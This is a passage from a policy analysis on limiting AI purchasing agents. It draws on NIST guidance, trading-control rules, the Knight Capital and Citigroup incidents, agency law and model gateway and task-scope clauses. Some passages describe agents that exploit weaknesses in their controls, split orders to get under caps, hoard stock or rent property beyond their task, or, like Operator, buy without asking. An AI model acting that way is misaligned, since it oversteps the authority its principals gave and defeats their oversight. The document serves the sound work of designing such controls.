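The main federal work on standards for agents is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical standards and guidelines but doesn't regulate companies. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (February 2026) supports industry-led standards, open protocols for communication between agents, and research on security and identity.

One early result, from the same month, was a concept paper by NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks whether an agent should have a fixed identity or a temporary one that depends on the task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke the cryptographic keys that agents use to prove who they are.

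Whether an agent's identity is fixed or temporary affects how limits work. A temporary identity makes it easy to end an agent's permissions when its task ends. But if the manufacturer's payment system counts spending by identity, an agent that gets a new identity for each order also gets a new $40,000 allowance. To prevent this, the cap would have to apply to the company or the whole deployment.

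Some of the necessary technology already exists. NIST notes that organisations can issue tightly scoped digital credentials that work only with a particular service. The purchasing agent, for example, could have a credential that the ordering system accepts and the bank rejects. NIST also warns that modern authorisation software doesn't by itself prevent companies from granting access too broadly. It has continued this work in a blog series on agent identity, which includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

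In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. The practices are voluntary (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The full document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), is mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers. They recommend giving agents clear instructions about the task's scope and only the access they need, and having ways to block or terminate an agent quickly. Developers of these controls should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in them often.

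The agencies also define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies or controls. Unauthorised financial transactions are one example.

It is unclear whether the definition covers buying three years' worth of cardboard. If the agent stays within its spending caps, it has broken no explicit limit. The company could argue that it had an implicit policy against hoarding, but its case would be much stronger if it had written down that 60 days' supply was enough.

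### Industry standards and security guidance

Industry standards don't fill this gap. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, specifies how an organisation should manage its use of AI, and independent auditors can certify compliance. It leaves figures such as a maximum order value to the organisation. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has a catalogue of threats to agents, which IMDA recommends to deployers. NIST (2026) is seeking comments until 18 December on a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems. Both documents deal mainly with outsiders who manipulate an agent, rather than with failures that involve no attacker, such as an agent that overbuys because its instructions have no endpoint.

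### Which limits have numbers

The table compares seven kinds of limit. "Advice" means a voluntary recommendation without a number, "duty" means a binding requirement without a number, and "rule" means a specific restriction that isn't numerical. The companies' row covers the limits that Dayos, Terminal 3 and Cyber Sierra set for themselves, and the US row covers the technical controls in the October practices.

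| Instrument and status | Scope | Autonomy | Time | Computing | Spending | Stopping | Acquisitions and effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA framework (voluntary, May 2026) | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| Companies' own limits (voluntary) | Rule | Rule | Number | Nothing | Number | Number | Nothing |
| NIST, NSA and CISA (voluntary, October 2026) | Advice | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Advice | Advice |
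| EU AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems (binding once the duties apply) | Duty | Duty | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Duty | Nothing |
| GDPR (binding, May 2018) | Duty | Duty | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Duty, for personal data |
| UK consumer law (binding, April 2025) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Duty, for consumers |

Companies chose all the numbers themselves. The closest things to a computing budget are IMDA's suggestion of rate limits on tools and Cyber Sierra's three-round limit, but a single round could use any amount of computing. None of the three binding laws limits how long an agent may run or how much it may spend, even though a company's own systems already record both.

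## Learning from the rules on algorithmic trading

Firms that trade shares by computer are already subject to the kind of law that doesn't exist for the purchasing agent. In the United States and the European Union, binding rules require their systems to check each order against numerical limits before it reaches an exchange, and to block any order that fails. The rules matter most for algorithmic trading, in which software decides whether to place an order, or sets its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human involvement.

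### One order through the US checks

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, or give customers direct access to one (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010).

Suppose an investment fund's software sends its broker an order for 10,000 shares at $40 each. Under the rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the broker needs controls that check four things before the $400,000 order goes any further:

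1. The order comes from a person and an account that the broker has approved in advance.
2. The fund may trade this share, and the order meets any other legal requirement that applies before entry.
3. The order keeps both the fund and the broker within preset credit or capital thresholds. If the fund has a $5 million threshold and has used $4.8 million of it, the system must reject the order, even though $400,000 is a modest sum by itself.
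4. The price and size are plausible, and the order doesn't look like a duplicate.

If the order passes and the trade goes through, the broker's surveillance staff receive an immediate report.

The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so the fund can't raise its own threshold. The only exception is that the broker may hand over specific regulatory checks, such as the second one, to a customer that is itself a registered broker or dealer and can carry them out more effectively. The broker remains responsible for those checks, and it can't hand over the financial thresholds. At least once a year, it must review how well the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

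The rule contains no dollar figures. It requires "appropriate" thresholds and leaves the broker to choose them, so it is a broad standard that obliges each firm to write a precise rule for itself. A broker that sets an absurdly high threshold breaks the law, but the regulator may not find out until something goes wrong.

### The EU's longer list

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is more detailed. Before an investment firm deploys a trading algorithm, it must set limits on how many financial instruments the algorithm trades, on the price, value and number of its orders, on the positions it takes, and on how many venues it uses. The firm must then apply several controls as orders go in. The last column gives invented equivalents for the purchasing agent.

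| Control | What it blocks | Purchasing equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders outside a set price range | No box at more than twice its usual price |
| Maximum order value | Orders worth an unusually large sum | $5,000 per order |
| Maximum order volume | Orders for an unusually large quantity | 20,000 boxes per order |
| Message limit | Excessive numbers of new, changed or cancelled orders | 50 order messages a day |
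| Repeated-execution throttle | A strategy that has run a set number of times, until a designated employee re-enables it | A pause after ten orders |

Value and volume limits catch different mistakes. If a typo in a price list set the price of a box at one cent, the agent could order 400,000 boxes for $4,000, and only the volume limit would block the order.

The throttle comes closest to limiting how much the software attempts, because it counts how often the software acts and not just the size of each action. A person must decide whether the software should continue, but this safeguard fails if an employee re-enables the software without checking what it has done.

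The firm must also count every order towards its limits as soon as it sends the order. A drafter should copy this rule, because if the manufacturer's system counted only paid invoices, the agent could commit the company to $200,000 of cardboard before the first bill arrived.

When something goes wrong, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. This "kill functionality", as the regulation calls it, doesn't reverse completed trades. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order.

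Firms may release a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. A similar procedure would let the manufacturer place a $5,200 emergency order without raising the cap for later orders.

The regulation requires monitoring systems to raise alerts within five seconds and annual stress tests to use twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. These figures concern how well the controls work, but each firm chooses its own maximum order value. If a client trades through a firm's market access, only that firm may set or change the limits it applies to the client.

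### Knight Capital: no check at the last step

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, sent out faulty orders for about 45 minutes and ultimately lost over $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to Knight's router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. When Knight updated the router, a technician missed one of its eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and some of the day's orders activated that code.

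The old code once had a counter that stopped it from sending more orders after it had filled the customer's request. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and didn't retest the code. So in 2012, the server kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold enough, making more than 4 million trades to fill 212 customer orders.

Knight had checks at earlier stages but no adequate check between the router and the market. For example, nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to any software that could stop orders. Instead, staff watched a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff made the problem worse by removing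 the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. It also faulted the chief executive's annual certification, in which the executive attested that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule but not that its controls complied. A certificate for the purchasing agent should therefore state that the system rejects every order above $5,000, not that the company has a procedure for large orders.

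Knight's router would look extremely ambitious on the full-stockroom test because it kept acquiring shares after it had finished its task. The cause was a missing counter, not a goal of owning more shares, but this difference doesn't matter for a gateway, a system that checks actions before they take effect. Comparing the router's output with the customers' requests would have caught the fault. Comparing the boxes on order with the boxes the factory needs would likewise catch a hoarding agent, but a $40,000 monthly cap makes neither comparison.

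### Citigroup: missing, loose and overridden limits

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker intended to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the mistake created a basket, or group of orders, worth $444 billion. A price feed was down, so one field on the screen showed the quantity multiplied by a default price of −1. The trader checked that field, saw −58,000,000 and continued.

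| Stage | Orders left | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| After hard blocks in the order-entry system | 291 | $196 billion |
| After further blocks in the trading system | 284 | $189 billion |
| After suspensions during trading | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the basket, about 14 minutes after entering it. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

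The most important missing control was a hard block on the basket's total value. The FCA concluded that this block would have prevented the incident, and Citigroup's New York desk had one in place since 2013.

Other limits were too loose. The hard block on individual orders was $2 billion. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved by 15%. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and hadn't reviewed it since.

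The trader also overrode the soft blocks, which are warnings that a user can dismiss. The system put 711 warnings in a single pop-up, with only the first 18 lines visible, and let the trader dismiss all the soft ones without scrolling down. One of them should have shown that the basket exceeded $100 million, but because of the missing price data, it showed only that the system couldn't find the value.

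The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined it another £33,880,000 in its *Final Notice* (2024). It also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time, which couldn't reveal gaps in the path an order takes through all of them.

Citigroup then introduced a hard block of $4 billion per basket and lowered its existing block on individual orders to $250 million. The basket limit is still almost 70 times the size of the trade the trader intended, so a limit chosen to stop a catastrophe can still allow a very large mistake.

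Traders can also get around a limit on single orders by splitting the order. In 2018, an exchange rejected an order from Citigroup for 3,516,027 shares because it exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit. Staff split it in two, but only the first half reached the closing auction in time, and the firm lost $2.7 million. Citigroup's internal review concluded that its software should have been able to split such orders. Splitting this order was legitimate because a client wanted the whole trade, but a purchasing agent could use the same method to buy $50,000 of cardboard under a $5,000 per-order limit.

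### Detailed requirements or broad principles

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, tried to write more detailed requirements and gave up. Its 2015 proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (Regulation AT), would have required risk controls at the trading firm, the clearing firm that handles its trades, and the exchange. Trading firms would also have had to test and monitor their algorithms and submit compliance reports. Some would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time and give it their source code without a subpoena.

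In June 2020, the CFTC voted 3–2 to withdraw the proposal. It put forward three principles in its place and adopted them that December. The principles require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading. Exchanges must also apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders and notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. An exchange complies if its rules and controls are "reasonably designed" for the purpose.

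The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) includes statements for and against withdrawing the proposal. Heath Tarbert, then the chairman, argued that the proposal would have "frozen in time" a set of controls from 2015, although futures volumes had since grown by more than 50%. He also thought exchanges understood their own risks better than the regulator did. Commissioner Brian Quintenz added that exchanges and trading firms already had good reason to protect themselves.

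Commissioner Rostin Behnam objected that the principles left key terms undefined and asked exchanges to do little they weren't already doing. In 2019, message traffic in one futures market had reportedly risen tenfold, and the exchange tightened its rules only afterwards. Behnam thought mandatory message limits could have prevented this. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2020), he also warned that vague principles gave the CFTC a "blank check" to demand more later. Commissioner Dan Berkovitz supported the principles as a limited step but opposed withdrawing Regulation AT because parts of it were still useful.

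Knight is a strong counterexample to Quintenz's argument. The firm lost about 38 times as much from the faulty trades as from the penalty, so it had a strong financial reason to prevent them. Tarbert's argument is stronger for AI agents, which change faster than trading software did. But a rule can be detailed without specifying technology. The SEC's rule sets out broad types of check, such as a capital threshold, and lets the broker choose the figures and the software.

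A purchasing rule could do the same. If it only required the manufacturer to take reasonable steps against overbuying, the manufacturer could argue that a $5 million cap was reasonable. A rule that required a maximum stock level, with written reasons for the figure, would give a regulator something specific to challenge.

### Supervising AI in trading

On 26 February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, published guidance for the national authorities that supervise algorithmic trading. ESMA (2026) says the guidance focuses on areas where these authorities' practices have diverged, including pre-trade controls, testing and outsourcing. Their practices diverged even though the regulation already lists the controls one by one, which is a warning for drafters. The guidance draws on a 2024 review of firms' pre-trade controls, which Deloitte's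 *Mind the Gaps* describes as a follow-up to the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets.

The guidance also covers the use of AI in trading and, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, isn't binding. Its definition of algorithmic trading may be the most useful part for writing rules on agents. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* reports that trading can count as algorithmic even when people intervene, if an algorithm determines at least one parameter of the order. Software that only routes orders or processes completed trades doesn't count. Under that definition, a trade would fall under the rules even if an AI model chose only the price. A purchasing law with the same threshold would cover an agent that chooses how many boxes to buy, even if a human buyer picks the supplier and approves the order.

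### Which agent actions resemble trades

Three features make trades easy to check. Trades pass through a gateway, because a customer can reach an exchange only through a firm that has access. They use standard messages, with separate fields for details such as price and quantity. They are also all valued in money, so software can add them up. AI agents' actions often lack at least one of these features.

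| Agent's action | Gateway | Standard message | Common unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order boxes through the company's purchasing system | Yes | Yes | Money |
| Pay an invoice | Yes, the payment system | Yes | Money |
| Accept a contract on a supplier's website | Only if the company controls what the browser can submit | No, each site differs | Money for the price, nothing for an exclusivity term |
| Email a supplier | Yes, the mail server | Only for the address fields | None |
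| Read sales forecasts | Yes, the database | Usually | None |
| Create a helper agent | Yes, if the agent platform controls this | Usually | Only a count of agents |

When an agent's actions can't be measured in units of value, a rule can limit the number of actions instead, as the EU's message limits do. But this doesn't restrict what each action contains, so an agent limited to 50 emails a day could still send an invented quote in every one.

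The gateway is also harder to secure. No one controls access to every cardboard supplier the way brokers control access to exchanges. An agent with a browser, an email account and a company card number has several ways to buy boxes, and a check in the purchasing system covers only one of them. The law would have to require the company to close the others.

Trading controls mainly guard against faulty software, typing errors and customers who exceed their credit. As an ordinary program with a bug, Knight's router didn't look for another route to the market, but an AI agent might. In their October practices, the US agencies tell developers to expect agents to exploit weaknesses in the controls on them. The agent therefore shouldn't have any access to the gateway's settings.

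### A gateway clause for the purchasing agent

These lessons suggest a clause along the following lines:

> 1. The deployer must route every purchase, contract and payment by the agent through one control system (the gateway), and must not give the agent any other way to commit the deployer's money.
> 2. The gateway must reject any order that:
>    - exceeds the maximum order value, counting every payment the order commits the deployer to;
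>    - would take total orders in any 30-day period above the period limit, counting each order from the moment the agent places it;
>    - would take stock, including goods on order, above the maximum stock level;
>    - goes to a supplier that the deployer has not approved; or
>    - appears to duplicate an earlier order.
> 3. If the gateway lacks the data for a check, it must reject the order.
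> 4. After a set number of orders, the gateway must block further orders until a designated employee re-enables the agent.
> 5. Neither the agent nor the staff who use it may change these limits. A designated officer must set them, record the reasons, and review them before each deployment and after any temporary increase.
> 6. In exceptional circumstances, a designated employee may release a single rejected order after someone outside the purchasing team has verified it.

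Suppose the manufacturer sets the limits at $5,000 per order, $40,000 per 30 days and 60 days' supply. With the stockroom full, the gateway would reject the eight $4,900 orders for unneeded boxes, even though they satisfy both spending limits. It would also reject a five-year contract at $3,000 a month, because the whole commitment is $180,000. The third paragraph covers failures like Citigroup's missing price feed. If the stock database went offline, the agent couldn't order anything, and a person would have to release urgent orders one at a time.

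The stock check fails if the agent can edit the stock count. It also fails if the company sets the maximum at ten years' supply, although its written reasons for that limit would be hard to defend. The gateway can block an order for a box-making machine as outside the agent's task only if the company has defined what counts as packaging.

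## Writing the task scope

The definition of "packaging" belongs in the task scope, the written statement of what the agent may do. Companies have given human buyers, brokers and managers such instructions for centuries. Agency law, which governs acting on someone else's behalf, covers what happens when the instructions are vague or the person acting ignores them. It doesn't apply directly to software, but a drafter can use it to identify what a scope has to specify.

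### Authority in agency law

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the main American rules. The full Restatement is a summary of court-made law by the Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Courts often follow it, although it isn't legislation. In its terms, the principal gives the task and the agent carries it out.

Suppose the manufacturer had hired a human buyer. The buyer has actual authority to do something if they reasonably believe, from what the manufacturer has said or done, that the manufacturer wants them to do it. The instruction "Order more medium boxes" gives the buyer actual authority to do that.

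A task scope that states an objective also gives the agent implied authority for acts "necessary or incidental" to that objective, as a reasonable person would understand it. In Open Casebook's *Agency*, a teaching text, someone who has to drive a package across the country may buy fuel on the principal's behalf, but not a games console. The text also asks whether an instruction to repair a car's brakes would authorise the mechanic to open a laboratory and develop better ones.

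Implied authority can cover expensive choices. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) describes an assistant who must get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by 9 a.m. and picks a $150 courier over a $75 one. The assistant probably has the authority to do this, because the boss stressed the deadline and never mentioned the price.

Apparent authority can bind the company to an order it had forbidden. If the company introduces the buyer to suppliers as its head of packaging but privately caps orders at $5,000, a supplier who doesn't know about the cap can usually enforce a $7,000 order. The company can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the buyer rents a warehouse without permission and the company moves its boxes in knowing the terms, the company has probably ratified the lease.

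A buyer also needs authority to hand part of the work to a sub-agent, and remains responsible to the company for what the sub-agent does.

Under the Restatement, an agent's actual authority ends, even if no one revokes it, once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. For example, a human buyer who finds the stockroom full should conclude that the company would not want another order. But apparent authority can outlast actual authority. A supplier that has filled the buyer's orders for 90 days may reasonably assume on day 91 that the next one is authorized, so the company has to tell its suppliers when the arrangement ends.

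### Why software is not a legal agent

Only a person can be an agent in this sense. *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* (Powell, 2020) explains that the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Desai and Riedl add that agency depends on consent, which software can't give, and that the law disciplines agents with penalties, which software doesn't fear. They also warn that companies might call software an agent to avoid responsibility. A tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its customer-service chatbot, which had wrongly promised a discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

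*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of the debate, describes two proposals to change the law. Lior would recognise programs as agents, and O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI systems legal duties without making them legal persons. A purchasing rule can work without either change because it can place every duty on the deployer.

American law can already attribute a program's orders to its user. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. The Act attributes an electronic order to a person if it was that person's act, which includes orders sent by the person's software. The official comments give an example close to the manufacturer's, a computer programmed to order goods when it receives stock information. The Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction* provision, which enacts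 another part of the Act, lets two companies' programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

This makes it hard for the manufacturer to disown an order. It could argue that a supplier had no good reason to think a human buyer had authority, but an order placed by software starts out as the manufacturer's own act. The manufacturer might still avoid being bound by an obviously mistaken order, since the computer in the official example stays "within particular parameters" and, under the Act, an order's effect depends on the circumstances and other law.

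A task scope therefore gives the company little protection against its suppliers. It is useful mainly because the company can build controls from it and a regulator can compare it with what the agent did.

### Can software enforce these duties better than law?

Desai and Riedl think software can often keep an agent within its limits. They treat agency law as a list of harms, then look for software that prevents them. A human agent can ignore an instruction and face the consequences later, but a software agent usually affects other systems through APIs (interfaces that accept requests in a fixed format), and those systems can refuse its requests.

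In one of Desai and Riedl's examples, a historian asks an agent to acquire any references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent tries to buy a rare book after competing pricing algorithms have driven its price up to $24 million. The historian's card company declines the payment because it exceeds the credit limit. Desai and Riedl also argue that online sellers can verify a buyer's identity and ability to pay, which is more reliable than trusting a human agent's word.

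The book example works because the price is absurd. The same article mentions a real case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. Operator should have asked before buying, but the user, a Washington Post journalist, reported that it didn't. A credit limit wouldn't have stopped the purchase, although a notification from the card company gave the journalist a chance to cancel. A warehouse lease at $900 a month would get past a credit limit in the same way, because an interface can enforce only the boundaries someone has specified.

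In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, doubts that anyone can specify all the boundaries. Kolt's example is an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The user hasn't stated which platforms, products or sales tactics are acceptable, and listing every unacceptable one would take more work than the agent saves. Kolt would fill such gaps with a general duty of loyalty, and suggests training agents to be uncertain about what the user wants so that they ask more often.

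He also points out that bonuses and fines don't motivate software, and that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, which incentives wouldn't fix. His broader remedies are to make agents more visible to regulators and users, settle who is liable, and consider people other than the user. Desai and Riedl object that these ideas don't give engineers anything concrete to build.

Desai and Riedl agree with Kolt about loyalty, though. They describe an agent that has to buy a record player for less than $450 and pays $350, although another shop sells the same model for $300. The agent's maker may earn a commission from the more expensive shop, yet the purchase would pass every spending check. They would train models to be loyal and to disclose that they are acting for someone, in addition to the usual aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

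An AI agent's loyalty is harder to secure because several companies are involved. *AI Agents are not ready* contrasts the textbook human agent, who serves one principal, with an AI agent that depends on a model trainer, a host and a developer as well as the user. *AI agent agency* warns that comparing AI agents to human agents may lead consumers to assume the software owes them loyalty when it doesn't.

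A drafter can make the supplier's name, the product code and the delivery date hard limits, because the gateway can check them. The gateway can't check why the agent chose one supplier over another, but the scope can require the agent to save every quote it compared, so that an auditor could find the $300 record player.

### From doctrine to fields

Two recent proposals describe what such a document should contain. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes a delegation policy with six parts: purpose, authority, information and memory, coordination, assurance, and evolution (changes to the model or tools). The authority part sorts actions into three tiers, much as Dayos did with its IT tickets.

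Before writing the policy, a team has to justify using an agent at all. In the paper's examples, a hospital discharge system passes this test because it has to reconcile clinical notes, pharmacy records and insurers' letters, and the team commits in advance to cutting delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. A code-review agent fails because a simpler program built on a language model would do. The manufacturer might find that an ordinary script can reorder standard boxes and that only comparing quotes and chasing late deliveries need an agent, which would narrow the scope before anyone drafted it.

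*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes an "operating envelope" that specifies what an agent may do, which accounts, data and tools it may use, and which outside parties it may deal with. The envelope also sets how long the permission lasts and what triggers escalation or revocation. In the paper's example, a fictional bank's assistant explains bills and arranges payments that the client approves, but it may not trade investments or assess creditworthiness. A new source of bills stays outside the envelope until the bank has tested it.

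The table turns agency law's questions into eight fields and shows where each proposal covers them.

| Field | Question it answers | Arora and colleagues | Cuneo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Whose interests count? | Names the intended stakeholders | Names accountable owners in a separate charter |
| Purpose | What is the task, and how much is enough? | Goal and success criteria | Outcomes, in the charter |
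| Actions | What may the agent do, and what is forbidden? | Three tiers | Permitted and prohibited actions |
| Counterparties | With whom may it deal? | No separate field | Yes |
| Data | What may it read and keep? | Yes, with detailed rules on memory | Yes |
| Duration | When does the permission end? | Deadlines, as part of the purpose | Yes |
| Delegation | May it use other agents? | Rules for handing over work | A check that access limits survive delegation |
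| Gaps | What happens when the instructions run out? | Rules for asking and escalating | Rules for escalating and revoking |

Neither proposal has much supporting evidence yet. Arora and colleagues consulted two senior practitioners, and Cuneo and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented bank. Both proposals also let the company decide how broad the permission is, so a company could complete either document honestly and still authorise almost anything.

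### How objects clauses stopped working

British lawmakers tried to limit companies to their stated purposes and eventually gave up. A nineteenth-century company had to register an objects clause listing the businesses it could carry on. The Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company's clause covered making railway carriages and working as "mechanical engineers, and general contractors". Its directors acquired the right to build a railway in Belgium and hired a contractor, Riche, to build it.

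The company later backed out, and Riche sued. In *Ashbury v Riche* (1875), the House of Lords ruled that the contract was void because building the railway fell outside the company's objects, and that even a unanimous shareholder vote could not make it valid. The courts assumed that outsiders had read the register, so the contractor bore the consequences of a limit that the company had written and its directors had ignored.

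Lawyers responded by writing longer clauses. One rubber company listed around 30 objects and added that each was independent of the others. In *Cotman v Brougham* (1918), the House of Lords reluctantly accepted that the company could underwrite shares in an oil business. In *Bell Houses v City Wall Properties* (1966), the Court of Appeal upheld a clause that let a housebuilder enter any other business its directors thought would go well with the existing one.

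By 2006, objects clauses posed little risk to well-advised companies. The Companies Act 2006 made a company's objects unrestricted unless the company chooses to restrict them. Directors must still obey any restriction, but a contract that falls outside it is no longer void for that reason.

Task scopes could go the same way. If a scope had the power to void contracts, suppliers would have to read it before accepting an order, and they would prefer customers with wide scopes. If it only exposed the deployer to a fine, the deployer's lawyers would still want it as wide as possible. The modern British rule solves the first problem by separating the contract's validity from the duty to obey the limit. The second requires a restriction on how people write scopes. A clause could read:

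> 1. Before an agent starts work, the deployer must write a task scope, completing all eight required fields.
> 2. The scope must list the actions it permits. It must not permit an action on the ground that the agent or the deployer considers it useful.
> 3. If the agent acts outside the scope, the deployer is in breach, even if the deployer later approves the act or widens the scope.
> 4. A breach of this rule does not by itself invalidate a contract with a third party.

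The second paragraph rules out the housebuilder's clause. The third stops a company from using ratification to excuse a breach. The manufacturer could still adopt an unauthorised lease and owe the rent, but it would also have to answer to the regulator.

A company could still list 30 permitted actions, as the rubber company did. A regulator could require the company to justify each action by the stated purpose. Like other legal standards, this would leave some uncertainty, but "rent storage" would be hard to justify if the purpose is to keep 60 days' worth of boxes.

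### A bad scope and a good one

Here is a scope the manufacturer might write if nobody stopped it:

> The agent may take any action necessary or useful to keep the company supplied with packaging at the lowest cost, and any other action it reasonably considers beneficial to the company.

It sounds businesslike, and a human buyer with common sense might do no harm under it. But it has no upper limit and leaves "packaging" undefined. This version fills in the fields:

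> 1. **Principal.** The agent acts only for the manufacturer. The head of purchasing is responsible for it.
> 2. **Purpose.** The agent keeps the company's own factory stocked with the boxes, tape and filler on List A, up to 60 days' supply, including goods on order.
> 3. **Actions.** The agent may read stock levels, request and compare quotes, and place single orders for delivery within 30 days. It must save every quote. It may do nothing else. In particular, it must not rent property, buy equipment, borrow money, make false statements to suppliers, or accept terms that bind the company to future purchases.
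> 4. **Counterparties.** The agent may order only from suppliers on List B. It may request quotes from others.
> 5. **Data.** The agent may use stock records, price lists and the next 60 days of the production schedule. It must not use or keep other company data.
> 6. **Duration.** The permission ends after 90 days. Only the head of purchasing may renew it.
> 7. **Delegation.** The agent must not create or hire another agent, or ask a person to place an order on its behalf.
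> 8. **Gaps.** If this scope does not clearly permit an action, the agent must ask the head of purchasing and wait for approval. It must treat no reply as a refusal.

List A contains product codes, so the gateway can reject a box-making machine without interpreting the word "packaging". The last field replaces implied authority with a duty to ask, so nobody has to decide what the AI agent "reasonably believed".

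| Offer | Bad scope | Good scope |
|---|---|---|
| An unapproved supplier sells the same boxes for 15% less | The agent may order immediately | The agent may get a quote and ask the head of purchasing to add the supplier |
| An approved supplier offers 10% off for a two-year exclusive contract with no minimum order | The agent may sign | The agent must not sign, but may pass on the offer |
| A landlord offers warehouse space for $900 a month | The agent may sign if storage lowers the cost of boxes | The agent must not sign |

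In the unapproved supplier example, the good scope costs the factory money. If the factory normally spends $15,000 a month on packaging, a 15% discount is worth $2,250 a month, or about $75 a day, so waiting three days for an answer costs roughly $225. In return, someone can check that the supplier exists, delivers sound boxes and isn't a fraud. If the head of purchasing takes three months to reply, the company has a staffing problem, and rewording the scope won't solve it.

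The two-year contract shows why spending limits can't replace a scope. It has no minimum order, so it doesn't commit the company to spending anything and passes a $5,000 cap, but it takes away the company's freedom to buy elsewhere. The good scope prohibits it because exclusivity binds future purchases. The gateway would catch it only if the agent had to submit the contract's terms in a standard form. Even then, a supplier could put an exclusivity term in the small print of an ordinary order. The company could prevent that by ordering only on its own standard terms.

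The lease shows how a vague purpose can expand. A reasonable person probably wouldn't consider renting a warehouse incidental to buying a few weeks' worth of boxes. But under the bad scope, the agent may first buy three years' worth at a discount, and then the company needs somewhere to store them. Each purchase can make the next one "necessary". The 60-day limit prevents the first oversized purchase, and does more than the ban on leases to limit the scale of the agent's plans. Without it, an agent could keep buying listed products from approved suppliers indefinitely.

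### The cost for general-purpose agents

The good scope suits a repetitive job much better than it suits a general office assistant, which might book a flight, compare insurance quotes and order 200 boxes for a trade fair in one day. A scope wide enough for all three tasks would barely limit any of them, and writing a separate eight-field document for each would take longer than ordering the boxes by hand.

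An agent can also ask too many questions. Kolt notes that asking for clarification can undermine the point of delegating, and Desai and Riedl expect an agent that confirms every action to frustrate its users. Users who receive too many requests may also approve them without reading them.

One way to reduce the burden is to attach the scope to the task and keep the software general. The assistant could have broad permission to read public websites and draft documents, but need a specific scope before it spends money, signs anything or contacts outsiders. Similarly, Arora and colleagues recommend detailed policies for hospitals and only basic boundaries for low-risk developer tools. For the trade fair, the employee's request already includes the product, quantity and date. Software could turn the request into a short scope, and a signed purchase mandate could record the employee's approval.

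Standard scopes would help with common jobs such as booking travel or reordering supplies, and a trade association could write them more cheaply than each small firm could write its own. The regulator should refuse to recognise a standard scope for "general business tasks", since every deployer would choose it.

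## Setting autonomy levels and approval points

Under the good scope, the agent must ask the head of purchasing about anything unclear, but it can place any clearly permitted order without asking. An autonomy rule determines which of those orders need a person's approval. One way to write the rule is to define autonomy levels and attach duties to each. This works only if an inspector can tell which level an agent is on.

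### Five roles for the user

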